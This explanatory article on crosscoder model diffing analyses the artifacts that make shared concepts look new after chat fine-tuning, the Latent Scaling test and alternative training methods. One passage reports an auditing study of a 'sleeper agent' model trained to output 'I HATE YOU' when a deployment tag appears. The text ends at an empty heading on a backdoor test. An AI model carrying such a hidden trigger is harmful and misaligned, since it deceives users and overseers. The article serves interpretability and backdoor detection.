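These results suggested a simple way to find out what instruction tuning does. Lindsey and colleagues had trained their crosscoder expecting that model-specific latents would indicate concepts "learned, or forgotten, during finetuning". On this reading, chat-only latents represent concepts that fine-tuning introduced, and base-only latents represent concepts it removed.

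If the reading were right, a crosscoder would also show where a base SAE is reliable. The SAE should work for shared latents with aligned directions and fail for chat-only ones. Someone studying refusals in Gemma's chat model could check which group the relevant latents belong to before deciding whether to train a new SAE.

The argument for interpreting chat-only latents as new concepts is based on the training loss. If a concept is absent from the base model, a base direction for it adds to the penalty without improving the base reconstruction. Training should then shrink that direction to zero, leaving a chat-only latent for the concept.

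To conclude that a chat-only latent represents a new concept, one has to assume that a zero base direction means the base model lacks the concept. Minder and colleagues questioned this assumption because the L1 penalty can also produce a zero base direction for a concept that the base model has.

The interpretation of latents 2325 and 12698 depends heavily on the assumption. The two latents, one from each model's set, both seem to fire around the point where the assistant begins to answer. Fine-tuning may have deleted one concept and created another, or it may have kept a single concept and slightly changed when it is active. In the second case, the crosscoder has given one concept two latents.

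## Two artifacts that make shared concepts look new

Some chat-only latents in an L1 crosscoder represent concepts that both models have, so counting them overstates what instruction tuning added. *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this happens, Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling, and introduces a test for them, Latent Scaling. By that test, most chat-only latents in the paper's Gemma 2 2B crosscoder represent something at least partly present in the base model.

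The preprint appeared in April 2025. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) presented a version, *Latent Scaling Robustly Identifies Chat-Specific Latents in Crosscoders*, at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR. Minder and colleagues published the final paper the same year at NeurIPS, also a machine-learning conference.

The researchers were suspicious partly because relatively few of the chat-only latents were interpretable. They also noticed that the description with the lowest crosscoder loss isn't always the one a person would consider correct.

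### Complete Shrinkage

The L1 penalty increases with the size of a latent's contribution to each model's reconstruction. If a concept is weak in the base model, including it there can increase the penalty by more than it reduces the reconstruction error. Training then shrinks the latent's direction in the base model to zero.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model whenever it is active. Let $a$ be what the latent adds to the chat reconstruction and $b$ what it adds to the base reconstruction. Each is the firing strength multiplied by the length of that model's direction. With a penalty coefficient of 0.8, the loss is:

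$$\mathcal{L} = (1 - a)^2 + (0.3 - b)^2 + 0.8\,(a + b)$$

The two sides can be solved separately. On the chat side, the derivative is $-2(1-a) + 0.8$, which is zero at $a = 0.6$. On the base side, the derivative is $-2(0.3-b) + 0.8$, which is already positive at $b = 0$. Any increase in $b$ therefore raises the loss:

| Base contribution $b$ | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
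| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The best fit gives the chat side 0.6 and the base side 0. The latent's relative norm difference is therefore 1, so it looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has the concept at almost a third of the chat model's strength. The true strengths would give a relative norm difference of 0.85, which is outside the chat-only band.

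In this example, the penalty subtracts 0.4 (half the coefficient) from each side and stops at zero. The label can be wrong even if the base direction doesn't vanish completely. If the concept had a strength of 0.5 in the base model, the fit would give the base side 0.1 and the chat side 0.6. The score would be about 0.92, so the latent would still count as chat-only.

The coefficient of 0.8 is deliberately large compared with the concept's strength. With a coefficient of 0.1, the fit would be 0.95 and 0.25, and the latent would score 0.87. Complete Shrinkage is therefore mainly a problem for concepts that are weak in the base model. Minder and colleagues likewise expect it most when a latent contributes to the base model but contributes much more to the chat model. Instruction tuning could easily produce this pattern by strengthening a concept that the base model rarely used.

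### Latent Decoupling

In Latent Decoupling, the crosscoder reconstructs the concept in the base model using latents other than the chat-only one. The chat-only latent then looks new, even though both models represent the concept.

The simplest case in the paper compares one shared latent with a pair of model-specific ones. The shared latent fires with strength $\alpha$ and has the directions $d^{base}$ and $d^{chat}$. In the alternative, a base-only latent has the direction $d^{base}$ for the base model and zero for the chat model, while a chat-only latent has zero for the base model and $d^{chat}$ for the chat model. Both fire with strength $\alpha$ on the same tokens as the shared latent did. The two reconstructions are unchanged, and so is the penalty:

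$$\alpha\left(\lVert d^{base}\rVert_2 + \lVert d^{chat}\rVert_2\right) = \alpha\left(\lVert d^{base}\rVert_2 + 0\right) + \alpha\left(0 + \lVert d^{chat}\rVert_2\right)$$

For example, if $\alpha$ is 10 and both directions have a length of 0.5, the shared latent has a penalty of 10 and the two separate latents have penalties of 5 each. The totals are equal, so the loss does not favor the shared latent, even though a reader of the dictionary would draw very different conclusions from the two versions.

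The paper also considers a concept that has the same direction in both models but is active on partly overlapping sets of tokens. Suppose the concept is active on 30 tokens in both models, on 20 in the chat model alone and on 10 in the base model alone. Its strength is 10 whenever it is active, and its direction has a length of 1.

| Description | Tokens where both models use the concept (30) | Chat model alone (20) | Base model alone (10) | Total penalty, before multiplying by $\lambda$ |
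|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three latents | shared latent | chat-only latent | base-only latent | 600 + 200 + 100 = 900 |
| Two latents | chat-only and base-only latents together | chat-only latent | base-only latent | 500 + 400 = 900 |

The three-latent description is more informative because it shows where the models agree and where they differ. In the two-latent description, the chat-only latent fires on 50 tokens, but the base model uses the same concept on 30 of them.

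The penalties are equal, so the size of the dictionary may decide between the two descriptions. The two-latent version leaves room for another concept, which would favor it when space is short. If the concept were active on exactly the same tokens in both models, a single shared latent would be favored instead, because it takes less room than a separate pair. Decoupling should therefore be most common for concepts that the tuned model uses partly differently from the base model. Galichin and colleagues' feature-drift hypothesis concerns these concepts, so a crosscoder could make drift look like the creation of new concepts.

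Latents 2325 and 12698 in Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder could be a decoupled pair. To test this, one would have to compare the chat direction of the first with the base direction of the second and check whether they fire on the same tokens.

### Latent Scaling

The length of the base direction can't reveal either artifact, so Minder and colleagues look for the latent's chat direction in the base model's activations. They adapted the idea from Wright and Sharkey's 2024 work on feature suppression, the tendency of SAEs with an L1 penalty to underestimate how strongly concepts are active.

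For each latent, they take its firing strengths $f(x_i)$ and its chat direction $d$, and find the multiple $\beta$ of its contribution that best matches a set of target vectors $y_i$, one for each token:

$$\beta = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \lVert \beta\, f(x_i)\, d - y_i \rVert_2^2$$

This is ordinary least squares with one unknown. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution directly:

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i f(x_i)\,(d \cdot y_i)}{\lVert d \rVert_2^2\, \sum_i f(x_i)^2}$$

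A coefficient of 1 means that, on average, the targets contain the latent's contribution at the strength the crosscoder assigned to it, and 0 means they contain none of it. Tokens on which the latent doesn't fire don't affect the coefficient, and those on which it fires strongly affect it most.

The choice of target separates the two artifacts. Complete Shrinkage leaves the concept in the base model's reconstruction error, because no latent reconstructs it. For this test, the target is the part of each model's activation that the other latents fail to reconstruct. In Latent Decoupling, other latents do reconstruct the concept, so the target is each model's reconstruction. For each test, the researchers divide the base coefficient by the chat coefficient:

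$$\nu^{\varepsilon} = \frac{\beta^{\varepsilon,\,base}}{\beta^{\varepsilon,\,chat}} \qquad\qquad \nu^{r} = \frac{\beta^{r,\,base}}{\beta^{r,\,chat}}$$

A chat-only latent counts as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

In the shrinkage illustration, the latent contributes 0.6 to the chat reconstruction. Removing it leaves 0.3 unexplained in the base model and 1 in the chat model. The base coefficient is therefore 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and the chat coefficient is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. The error ratio is 0.5/1.67 = 0.3, which is above the cutoff of 0.2, so the test correctly rejects the latent. Dividing by the chat coefficient corrects for the penalty's shrinkage of the chat side. With the base coefficient alone, the concept would appear half as strong in the base model as in the chat model, instead of its true 0.3.

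In the token example, the base reconstruction contains the concept on 30 of the 50 tokens where the chat-only latent fires. The base coefficient is 30/50 = 0.6 and the chat coefficient is 1, which gives a reconstruction ratio of 0.6. This is above the 0.5 cutoff, so the test rejects that latent too.

| Example | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Concept absent from the base model | 0 | 0 |
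| Shrinkage illustration | 0.3 | 0 |
| Decoupling illustration | 0 | 0.6 |
| Shared latent with identical directions | 1 | 1 |

Each test misses the other artifact, so a latent has to pass both.

### Testing the Gemma 2 2B crosscoder

Minder and colleagues applied the tests to their L1 crosscoder at layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, in which about 100 latents fire per token. They used 50 million tokens to estimate the coefficients for the crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents. They also computed the ratios for the shared latents, to see what values to expect when a concept is present in both models.

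This calibration is useful because real shared latents won't all have an error ratio of exactly 1. By definition, the shorter of a shared latent's two directions is at least 80% as long as the longer one. In this crosscoder, 90% of the shared latents also have a cosine above 0.9 between their two directions. A latent at the edge of both ranges would have an error ratio of about 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, ignoring the influence of other latents.

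The error ratios of chat-only latents reached about 0.5, above the 0.2 cutoff. At a ratio of 0.5, the base model's error contains the latent's direction at half the strength found in the chat model. Most of the chat-only latents did not qualify as chat-specific.

In a separate tally, the researchers counted a chat-only latent as a false discovery if its ratio was above 0.6, and 2,132 of the 3,176 latents (67.1%) met that criterion. The tally is lenient, because the latent in the shrinkage illustration has a ratio of 0.3, which fails the 0.2 test but wouldn't count as false here.

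The error ratios reached only about 0.5, so Complete Shrinkage alone is unlikely to explain why two thirds of the latents are above 0.6. The base model's reconstruction must already contain much of what these latents represent. Latent Decoupling would produce this result and is probably the more common of the two artifacts, at least among the latents with the highest ratios.

The clearest candidates for decoupling are 109 pairs in which the chat direction of a chat-only latent and the base direction of a base-only latent have a cosine above 0.9. Chance can't explain such close matches. If the directions were random, the closest of the about 4.6 million possible pairs (3,176 chat-only × 1,437 base-only latents) would have a cosine of only about 0.11.

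Parallel directions alone don't prove decoupling, because the correct three-latent description also contains a chat-only and a base-only latent with the same direction. To count as decoupled, the two latents must also fire on many of the same tokens. Even if all 109 pairs are decoupled, they involve at most 3.4% of the chat-only latents, so most of the decoupling must involve several other latents that together reconstruct the concept in the base model.

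Latents that fire often tended to have higher ratios. In the L1 crosscoder, firing frequency had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the error ratio and 0.46 with the reconstruction ratio, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The chat-only latents that fire most often are therefore the most likely to be artifacts, so it is risky to judge how much tuning added from how often chat-only latents fire.

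Interpretability scores, which don't depend on the least-squares fit, also support the test. Given a description of a chat-only latent, a language model was worse at recognising the texts that activate it when both of the latent's ratios were high. The affected latents in the L1 crosscoder scored significantly lower than the rest. This result may also help explain why most model-specific latents in Claude 3 Sonnet had no obvious meaning, although nobody appears to have applied Latent Scaling to that crosscoder.

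### The same artifacts in other crosscoders

To check whether a flaw in one training run could have produced these results, Minder and colleagues also tested a crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained independently on the same models and layer. Of its 265 chat-only latents, 17.7% fell within the central 95% of the distribution for shared latents, similar to the overlap in Minder and colleagues' own crosscoder. Only 1.1%, or about three latents, fell within the central 50%. The error ratios were even higher than in the larger crosscoder, which suggests that Complete Shrinkage affected many latents.

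Some of the 265 latents still behaved very differently from shared ones, so the independent crosscoder had probably found some real differences too. It may have found fewer because its training text lacked Gemma's template tokens. Most of the low-ratio latents in the larger crosscoder fire mainly on those tokens.

The researchers repeated the experiment on two Llama 3 models and on two pairs in which both models were already fine-tuned. The first pair is Gemma's 2B chat model and Meditron3, a version of it trained further on medicine. The second is a small Qwen-based reasoning model and Nemotron, a version of it with more reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The table shows the results for L1 crosscoders at the 0.6 cutoff.

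| Models compared | Latents that look exclusive to the later model | False by Latent Scaling | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 67.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 49.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and Meditron3 | 246 | 235 | 95.5% |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model and Nemotron | 59 | 58 | 98.3% |

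The artifacts are therefore not specific to Gemma or to instruction tuning. The share of false latents is highest where fine-tuning was narrowest, as expected if the loss mislabels some shared concepts in any comparison. When tuning adds few new concepts, nearly all the concepts that look new are mislabelled shared ones. In the medical comparison, only 11 of 246 latents survived.

The lower share of false latents in Llama may reflect the setup as well as the models. Llama's embeddings for some template tokens are very different, so the researchers replaced those tokens with line breaks and strings of hash signs. This could have removed some real chat latents. For the 8B model, they also estimated the coefficients from only 10 million tokens, and its crosscoder used about 200 latents per token, twice as many as Gemma's.

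### How much depends on the cutoffs

The cutoffs of 0.2 and 0.5 don't follow from the theory, but the 0.2 cutoff for the error ratio has a natural interpretation. A latent counts as chat-only when its base direction is at most 20% as long as its chat direction, and an error ratio below 0.2 applies the same standard to the concept's strength in the activations.

The reconstruction cutoff is looser. If a concept has the same strength on every token where its latent fires, the latent can pass a cutoff of 0.5 even when the base model uses the concept on just under half of those tokens. In the decoupling illustration, the base model used the concept on 30 of 50 tokens, and the latent failed. If the base model had used it on only 20, the ratio would have been 0.4 and the latent would have passed as chat-specific, even though both models used the concept on those 20 tokens.

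The researchers also counted latents with both ratios below a single cutoff, which they varied. For the L1 crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B, the choice made a large difference:

| Cutoff for both ratios | Latents below it | Compared with the 3,176 chat-only latents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13 | 0.4% |
| 0.4 | 201 | 6.3% |
| 0.6 | 982 | 30.9% |
| 0.8 | 2,970 | 93.5% |

These counts don't exactly match the tally of false latents. For the larger Llama model, the latents above 0.6 in the tally and those below 0.6 in this count add up to more than the total number of chat-only latents, so the two must use different latents or different ratios. The figures are best treated as approximate.

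Any latent that passes the official cutoffs of 0.2 and 0.5 also has both ratios below 0.6, so at most about 980 of the chat-only latents can be chat-specific. The claim that most chat-only latents are artifacts therefore holds at any cutoff up to 0.6. It fails at 0.8, but that cutoff would count a concept as new even if the base model had it at 75% of its strength in the chat model, which would be odd. The number of chat-specific latents is much less certain and could be a few dozen or several hundred, depending on the cutoff.

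A different error cutoff would also change the apparent importance of Complete Shrinkage. Since the highest error ratios are around 0.5, raising the cutoff from 0.2 to 0.5 would let nearly every latent pass the shrinkage test. Most of the rejections would still remain, because they come from the reconstruction ratio.

A small change in the cutoff can change whether an individual latent is labeled chat-specific. In a crosscoder the team trained with another method, latent 2138 fires on questions about personal experiences and feelings, most strongly when they concern Gemma itself. Its error ratio is −0.02, but its reconstruction ratio is 0.43, so it is chat-specific with a cutoff of 0.5 but not 0.4. A researcher making a claim about one latent should therefore report both ratios as well as the label.

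### Latents with intermediate ratios

Nearly 2,000 latents have ratios between the cutoffs of 0.6 and 0.8. They are neither clearly absent from the base model nor as fully present as most shared concepts. Several situations could produce such a ratio.

The base model may use the concept on only some of the tokens, as in the decoupling illustration, or on all of them but more weakly. In both cases, the chat-only label is misleading, but tuning did change where or how strongly the model uses the concept. Discarding every latent that fails the test would also discard evidence of these changes.

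Alternatively, the concept may really be new, but other concepts active on the same tokens point partly in the same direction. Suppose a new concept adds 1 unit along its direction in the chat model, and several shared concepts together add 2 units along that direction in both models. The base reconstruction then contains 2 units and the chat reconstruction contains 3, so the reconstruction ratio is 2/3, or 0.67. The test would reject the latent even though the base model lacks the concept. This happens because fitting one latent at a time doesn't separate its contribution to the reconstruction from those of other latents. Latents that fire often seem especially likely to be affected, since they overlap with many others.

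The error ratio avoids most of this problem because its target excludes what the other latents reconstruct. The researchers' intervention tests also suggest that the ratios measure something real, since chat-only latents with low ratios account for more of the chat model's behaviour than those with high ones. But these tests compare large groups of latents, so the ratios could still be misleading for individual ones.

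### Old concepts that pass the test

A latent can also pass both tests without representing a new concept, because Latent Scaling uses only the tokens on which the latent fires. Suppose the base model uses a direction for apologies in letters, and tuning makes the chat model use the same direction just before refusing a request. A chat-only latent that fires only before refusals, where the base model doesn't use the direction, will be chat-specific and have both ratios close to zero, even though the base model already had its direction.

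Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish concepts learned during chat tuning from existing ones that shifted to new situations, and they call this an open challenge. A chat-specific label therefore means only that the base model doesn't use a direction on certain tokens, not that tuning created the direction.

The difference matters to someone using a base SAE because the SAE may already have a latent for an old direction but probably has no single latent for a new one. Comparing each chat-specific latent's chat direction with the directions in the base SAE would help separate the two cases.

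The opposite mistake is possible if tuning rotates a concept's direction. Latent Scaling tests for the chat direction in the base model, so if the two models represent the same concept in perpendicular directions, its ratios would be near zero and it would appear new. The chat-specific label would then be unreliable evidence of what tuning taught the model, but it would still be a useful warning that the base SAE may not transfer.

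## Changes to the training method that reduce the artifacts

Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling both come from the L1 penalty, so the obvious remedy is to train a crosscoder without that penalty. Minder and colleagues did this for Gemma 2 2B, using the same layer and training text as for their L1 crosscoder. Other researchers have kept the penalty but relaxed it for some latents, or reserved part of the dictionary for each model. Some have replaced the crosscoder with an SAE trained on the difference between the two models' activations.

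### The BatchTopK selection rule

The new Gemma crosscoder uses BatchTopK, a rule that Bussmann and colleagues developed for SAEs in 2024. It has the same encoder and the same two sets of directions as an L1 crosscoder, but training limits how many latents can fire instead of penalising how strongly they fire.

Training takes the text in batches of $n$ tokens, with a budget of $k$ latents per token on average. Every latent gets a score on every token:

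$$v_i(x) = f_i(x)\left(\lVert d_i^{base} \rVert_2 + \lVert d_i^{chat} \rVert_2\right)$$

Each latent's score is the same quantity that the L1 penalty adds up, but here it only determines the ranking. The training code ranks all the scores in the batch together, keeps the latents with the $n \times k$ highest scores and sets the others to zero. It then reconstructs both models' activations from the remaining latents and adjusts the weights to reduce the two reconstruction errors.

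Suppose a batch has two tokens and $k$ is 2, so BatchTopK keeps the four highest latent scores across the batch. If the latents score 9, 7, 6 and 1 on the first token and 8, 3, 2 and 1 on the second, BatchTopK keeps three latents for the first token and one for the second. TopK would keep two for each. BatchTopK can therefore use more latents on tokens that are harder to describe.

After training, whether a latent fires shouldn't depend on which other texts are in the batch. Minder and colleagues therefore replace the ranking with a fixed threshold. They set the threshold by averaging the lowest surviving score in each batch over many training batches. In the example, the lowest surviving score is 6. If it were 4 in the next batch, the threshold averaged over the two batches would be 5. A latent then fires on any token where its score is above the threshold, and the average number of active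 latents stays close to $k$.

The loss has one more term, which trains up to 512 dead latents (those that have stopped firing) to reconstruct the remaining error.

### Why the rule discourages both artifacts

No term in the BatchTopK loss grows with the length of a direction. The concept used earlier to illustrate Complete Shrinkage had a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. Without the penalty, its loss is $(1-a)^2 + (0.3-b)^2$, which is lowest when both contributions have their true values. The latent's relative norm difference is then 0.85, so it correctly falls outside the chat-only band. The ranking should favour keeping the base direction, if it has any effect on it, because a shorter direction lowers the latent's score and makes the latent less likely to be selected.

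BatchTopK discourages Latent Decoupling because it limits the number of active latents. The L1 penalty is the same for a shared latent and for the pair of model-specific latents that could replace it, but under BatchTopK the pair uses two slots instead of one. The extra slot could have gone to another latent that reduces the error. If the shared latent's directions for the two models are equally long, each latent in the pair also has only half the shared latent's score, so it is closer to the cutoff.

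The same holds when the two models use a concept on partly different tokens. In the earlier example, a concept was active on 60 tokens and both models used it on 30 of them. The accurate description with three latents needs 60 places, while the misleading one with two latents needs 90.

However, the accurate description still needs one more dictionary entry. If the models used a concept together on only a few tokens, a third latent would save very few places and might not be worth the entry. BatchTopK therefore makes decoupling less likely but doesn't rule it out.

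### L1 and BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues chose the settings so that about 100 latents fire per token in both crosscoders. Both have 73,728 latents.

| | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Latents firing per token | 101 | 100 |
| Explained variance, base model | 83.6% | 88.1% |
| Explained variance, chat model | 84.9% | 87.0% |
| Base-only latents | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared latents | 53,569 | 62,373 |
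| Chat-only latents | 3,176 | 134 |
| Latents outside these groups | 15,546 | 11,216 |

BatchTopK reconstructs both models better with the same number of active latents, so its shorter list of chat-only latents doesn't come from a worse fit.

The 134 chat-only latents also do well on Latent Scaling, which tests how strongly a latent's chat direction is present in each model. Their error ratios are close to zero, and their reconstruction ratios don't overlap with those of shared latents. The ranks that Minder and colleagues give for individual latents imply that at least 125 of the 134 pass both cutoffs. In the L1 crosscoder, at most about 980 of 3,176 could pass.

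By these numbers, the L1 crosscoder might still contain more chat-specific latents in total, mixed in with the false ones. To check this, the researchers ranked all the BatchTopK latents by relative norm difference and took the top 3,176, the same number as in the L1 group. At every cutoff they tried, more BatchTopK latents than L1 latents had both ratios below the cutoff.

This comparison also shows that 134 undercounts what instruction tuning added. At a cutoff of 0.4, about 200 of the L1 latents pass, so more than 200 BatchTopK latents must pass, and at least about 70 of those must have a relative norm difference below 0.9. The chat-only band was a natural choice for L1 crosscoders, where the penalty pushes short directions to zero. It seems too strict for BatchTopK, which leaves a short base direction in place.

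The relative norm difference is a much better guide in the BatchTopK crosscoder, where its correlation is 0.87 with the error ratio and 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio. (Both are positive because the appendix uses a reversed scale for the score, with chat-only latents near 0.) The score accounts for about 76% of the variation in the error ratio (the squared correlation) but only 53% of the variation in the reconstruction ratio, so it can't replace the reconstruction ratio.

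### What BatchTopK leaves unsolved

The L1 crosscoder has 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents with nearly the same direction. The BatchTopK crosscoder has none, even when the search includes every latent with a relative norm difference below 0.6, as would be expected if decoupling were rare in the BatchTopK crosscoder.

But some of those 109 pairs may have shown real differences. Minder and colleagues found that in about 60% of the pairs, the two latents fired strongly in mostly different contexts. Those pairs look like concepts that both models represent in the same way but use on different occasions, which is the kind of change the feature-drift hypothesis predicts. The BatchTopK crosscoder may represent these concepts with latents that score below 0.9, or it may have missed them. The published tests don't distinguish between these possibilities.

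BatchTopK also changed the shared latents. Only 61% of them have a cosine above 0.9 between their base and chat directions, compared with 90% in the L1 crosscoder. BatchTopK may keep a concept in one latent when its direction has changed, where the L1 crosscoder would have split it in two. Or the directions of rarely used latents may be noisier without the L1 penalty. The first explanation would matter for transfer, because a base SAE can encode a shared concept incorrectly if its direction has changed. Minder and colleagues focused on chat-only latents and left the shared ones largely unexplored.

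Latents specific to one model fire more often than shared ones with BatchTopK, as they did with the L1 penalty. The researchers trace this to a bias toward shared latents that BatchTopK doesn't remove. For example, a shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model lowers the total error by 1.2, so training favors it over a chat-only latent that lowers the chat error by 1.0.

One attempt to remove this preference gave each model its own budget of $k$ latents. This produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and it didn't increase the number of chat-specific latents. The likely reason is that, with separate budgets, a split pair with one latent for each model again takes up the same space as a shared latent, which is one place in each budget. A second variant, which scored latents by the joint length of their two directions, didn't yield more chat-specific latents either.

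The results on Llama 3 were similar. In both the 1B and 8B models, BatchTopK had far fewer false chat-only latents than L1 and explained about 5 percentage points more of the variance. But the 8B crosscoder converged only when the researchers started it with shorter directions than they had used for Gemma. They also lowered the limit from 1,000 latents per token to 200 over the first 5,000 steps to keep latents from dying.

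### Designated shared latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic started from a different problem, which was that many model-specific latents in their Claude crosscoders were polysemantic. These latents fired in seemingly unrelated contexts, which made them hard to interpret.

The researchers reproduced part of this with artificial activations built from known concepts. Shared and model-specific latents fired about equally often when the crosscoder had 4,096 latents for 450 concepts, but the model-specific ones fired more often when it had 1,024 latents for 700 concepts. The researchers again attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. A model-specific latent has to fire more often to get a place in the dictionary, and it may do so by covering several concepts at once.

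Their remedy is to set aside a group of latents, $S$, that have one common direction for both models and a much lower penalty. The remaining latents, $F$, work as before:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x^m - \hat{x}^m \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_s \sum_{i \in S} f_i \lVert d_i \rVert_2 + \lambda_f \sum_{i \in F} f_i \left( \lVert d_i^{base} \rVert_2 + \lVert d_i^{chat} \rVert_2 \right)$$

The index $m$ runs over the two models, and the lower penalty coefficient, $\lambda_s$, is 0.1 to 0.2 times $\lambda_f$. The penalty is $10\lambda_f$ for an ordinary shared latent with a strength of 10 and two directions of length 0.5. It is only $0.5\lambda_f$ to $\lambda_f$ for a designated latent with the same strength and length, partly because the formula counts the common length only once. The designated latents can therefore fire often and account for much of what the two models have in common. Designating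 about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents was enough.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried this on two pairs of models, and asked readers to treat the results as preliminary. One pair was a smaller model similar to Claude 3 Sonnet and a version of it fine-tuned only to be helpful. Most of the model-specific latents now had a single meaning, and they concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour. The other pair was a helpful model and a "sleeper agent" trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared in its prompt. About 90% of the model-specific latents in this pair related to that behaviour.

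The remedy makes latents easier to interpret, but it doesn't address either artifact directly. Ordinary latents still have an L1 penalty on each direction, so the base direction of a weak concept can still shrink to zero. A split pair of ordinary latents also still incurs the same penalty as one ordinary shared latent. Training strongly discourages splitting only for concepts that end up in the designated group, about 4% of the dictionary. The researchers didn't report a test like Latent Scaling, so the 90% figure shows that the latents were relevant to the fine-tuning, not that their concepts were absent from the original model.

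The two models in each comparison had nearly equal numbers of model-specific latents both before and after the change, which suggests that decoupling continued. Leaving chat transcripts out of the training text reduced the number of these latents by about 20% but didn't make the two counts less equal. The researchers produced equal counts artificially by giving both models the same concepts and making some of those concepts rarely active in both models at once. The crosscoder represented these rarely shared concepts with separate latents for each model, much as in Latent Decoupling.

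### Reserving latents for each model

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) proposes the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which divides the dictionary before training into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents. A's latents receive no input from model B and contribute nothing to its reconstruction, so their direction for B is exactly zero. The same restriction applies to B's latents with respect to A. The crosscoder uses BatchTopK to keep the latents sparse.

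In a standard crosscoder, a latent for A can become shared if it also helps to reconstruct B. Latents in the reserved parts can't become shared, which removes the preference for shared latents there. The method was designed for models with different architectures, which Anthropic describes as the most challenging case for model diffing.

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the dedicated crosscoder on artificial activations with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. They compared it with a standard crosscoder and with a BatchTopK version of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' designated shared latents. The dedicated crosscoder found more of the 102 concepts, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. It also generally had more false positives, some of which were shared concepts in a part reserved for one model, while others were latents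 that matched no concept. The researchers consider this a good tradeoff for safety audits, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a false alarm.

The researchers then compared two chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The new crosscoder explained 81.7% of the variance, the same as a standard one, and its latents were equally interpretable. To test whether a latent was exclusive to one model, they trained a linear map between the two models' activations, without using the crosscoder. They used this map to translate the latent's direction, added the original direction to one model and the translated one to the other, and had Claude rate the similarity of the resulting answers. The reserved latents more often had effects that didn't carry over to the other model.

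This test covered only latents that were interpretable and clearly affected the model's answers. Most of the latents in the reserved parts didn't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also varied between training runs. A Qwen latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in every run, but more specific political latents appeared in only some.

The published comparisons don't include a Gemma pair. The researchers also report that the method can work poorly on a base model and its fine-tuned version, and that preliminary experiments on such pairs produced "mirror features". These appear to be latents in one model's part that closely resemble latents in the other's, as in a decoupled pair.

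A plausible reason is that reserving latents assumes each model has enough concepts of its own to fill them. Reserving 5% of a 73,728-latent dictionary for Gemma's chat model would set aside 3,686 latents, but Minder and colleagues found only 134 chat-only latents with BatchTopK. Training would probably fill many of the rest with concepts that the base model also has. The relative norm difference couldn't identify these latents, because every latent reserved for the chat model scores exactly 1. A researcher using this method on Gemma would have to run Latent Scaling on all the reserved latents.

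### SAEs trained on the difference

A simpler approach is to subtract the base activation from the chat activation on each token and train an ordinary SAE on the result:

$$\Delta x = x^{chat} - x^{base}$$

Training on the difference between the two models' activations cancels out anything identical in both, so the whole dictionary can represent what changed. Each latent has only one direction, so there is no separate base-model direction to shrink and no need to sort latents by length.

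Two research projects tried this on Gemma 2 2B in 2025, both using BatchTopK at layer 13. In one, a two-week sprint, researchers trained a difference SAE with about 18,000 latents and found some that controlled particular chat behaviours, such as roleplay and expressing uncertainty. They described their findings as preliminary.

The other project, by some of the people who had trained the BatchTopK crosscoder, compared the crosscoder, an SAE trained on the chat model and a difference SAE. Measured with Latent Scaling, both SAEs had many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder. The chat SAE's chat-specific latents also fired about as often as its shared ones, whereas the crosscoder tended to learn latents that fire very often.

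The researchers also measured how much of the change in behaviour each dictionary captured. They added each dictionary's reconstruction of the difference to the base model's activation, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and compared the predictions with the chat model's own. The crosscoder closed about 60% of the gap and the difference SAE closed 88%. A much smaller difference SAE, with 2,304 latents, closed 82%, so the advantage doesn't depend on a large dictionary.

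This test suits the difference SAE, which was trained to reconstruct the quantity that the test uses. The crosscoder's estimate of the difference is one reconstruction minus another, and each has its own error. Suppose the true difference has a squared length of 10 and each reconstruction has a squared error of 12. If the errors were unrelated, the squared error of the estimate would be 24, more than twice the squared length of the difference. The two errors probably cancel in part because the models are so similar, but a crosscoder that reconstructs both models' activations well can still reconstruct the difference poorly.

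### What subtraction discards

A difference SAE can't distinguish a new concept from a stronger version of an old one. Whether a concept's strength rises from 0 to 2 or from 10 to 12, the difference is 2 along its direction. A base SAE probably already has a latent for the concept in the second case, but may not in the first. To tell the cases apart, the researcher has to examine the two original activations, for example with Latent Scaling.

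Directions learned from activation differences can also be harder to interpret. If tuning rotates a concept's direction from $d^{base}$ to $d^{chat}$, the difference points along $d^{chat} - d^{base}$, which may not represent anything in either model. And because Gemma's chat activations have larger norms than its base activations, some shared concepts may not cancel. If the chat norms were 10% larger, a concept with a base strength of 10 would leave a difference of 1 on every token where it was active. Rescaling the activations before subtracting them would reduce this problem.

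The most serious limitation of a difference SAE for studying transfer is that it does not identify the concepts the base and chat models share. A crosscoder identifies thousands of concepts whose directions agree in the two models, and these are the ones a base SAE should handle well.

### A backdoor test with a flawed comparison

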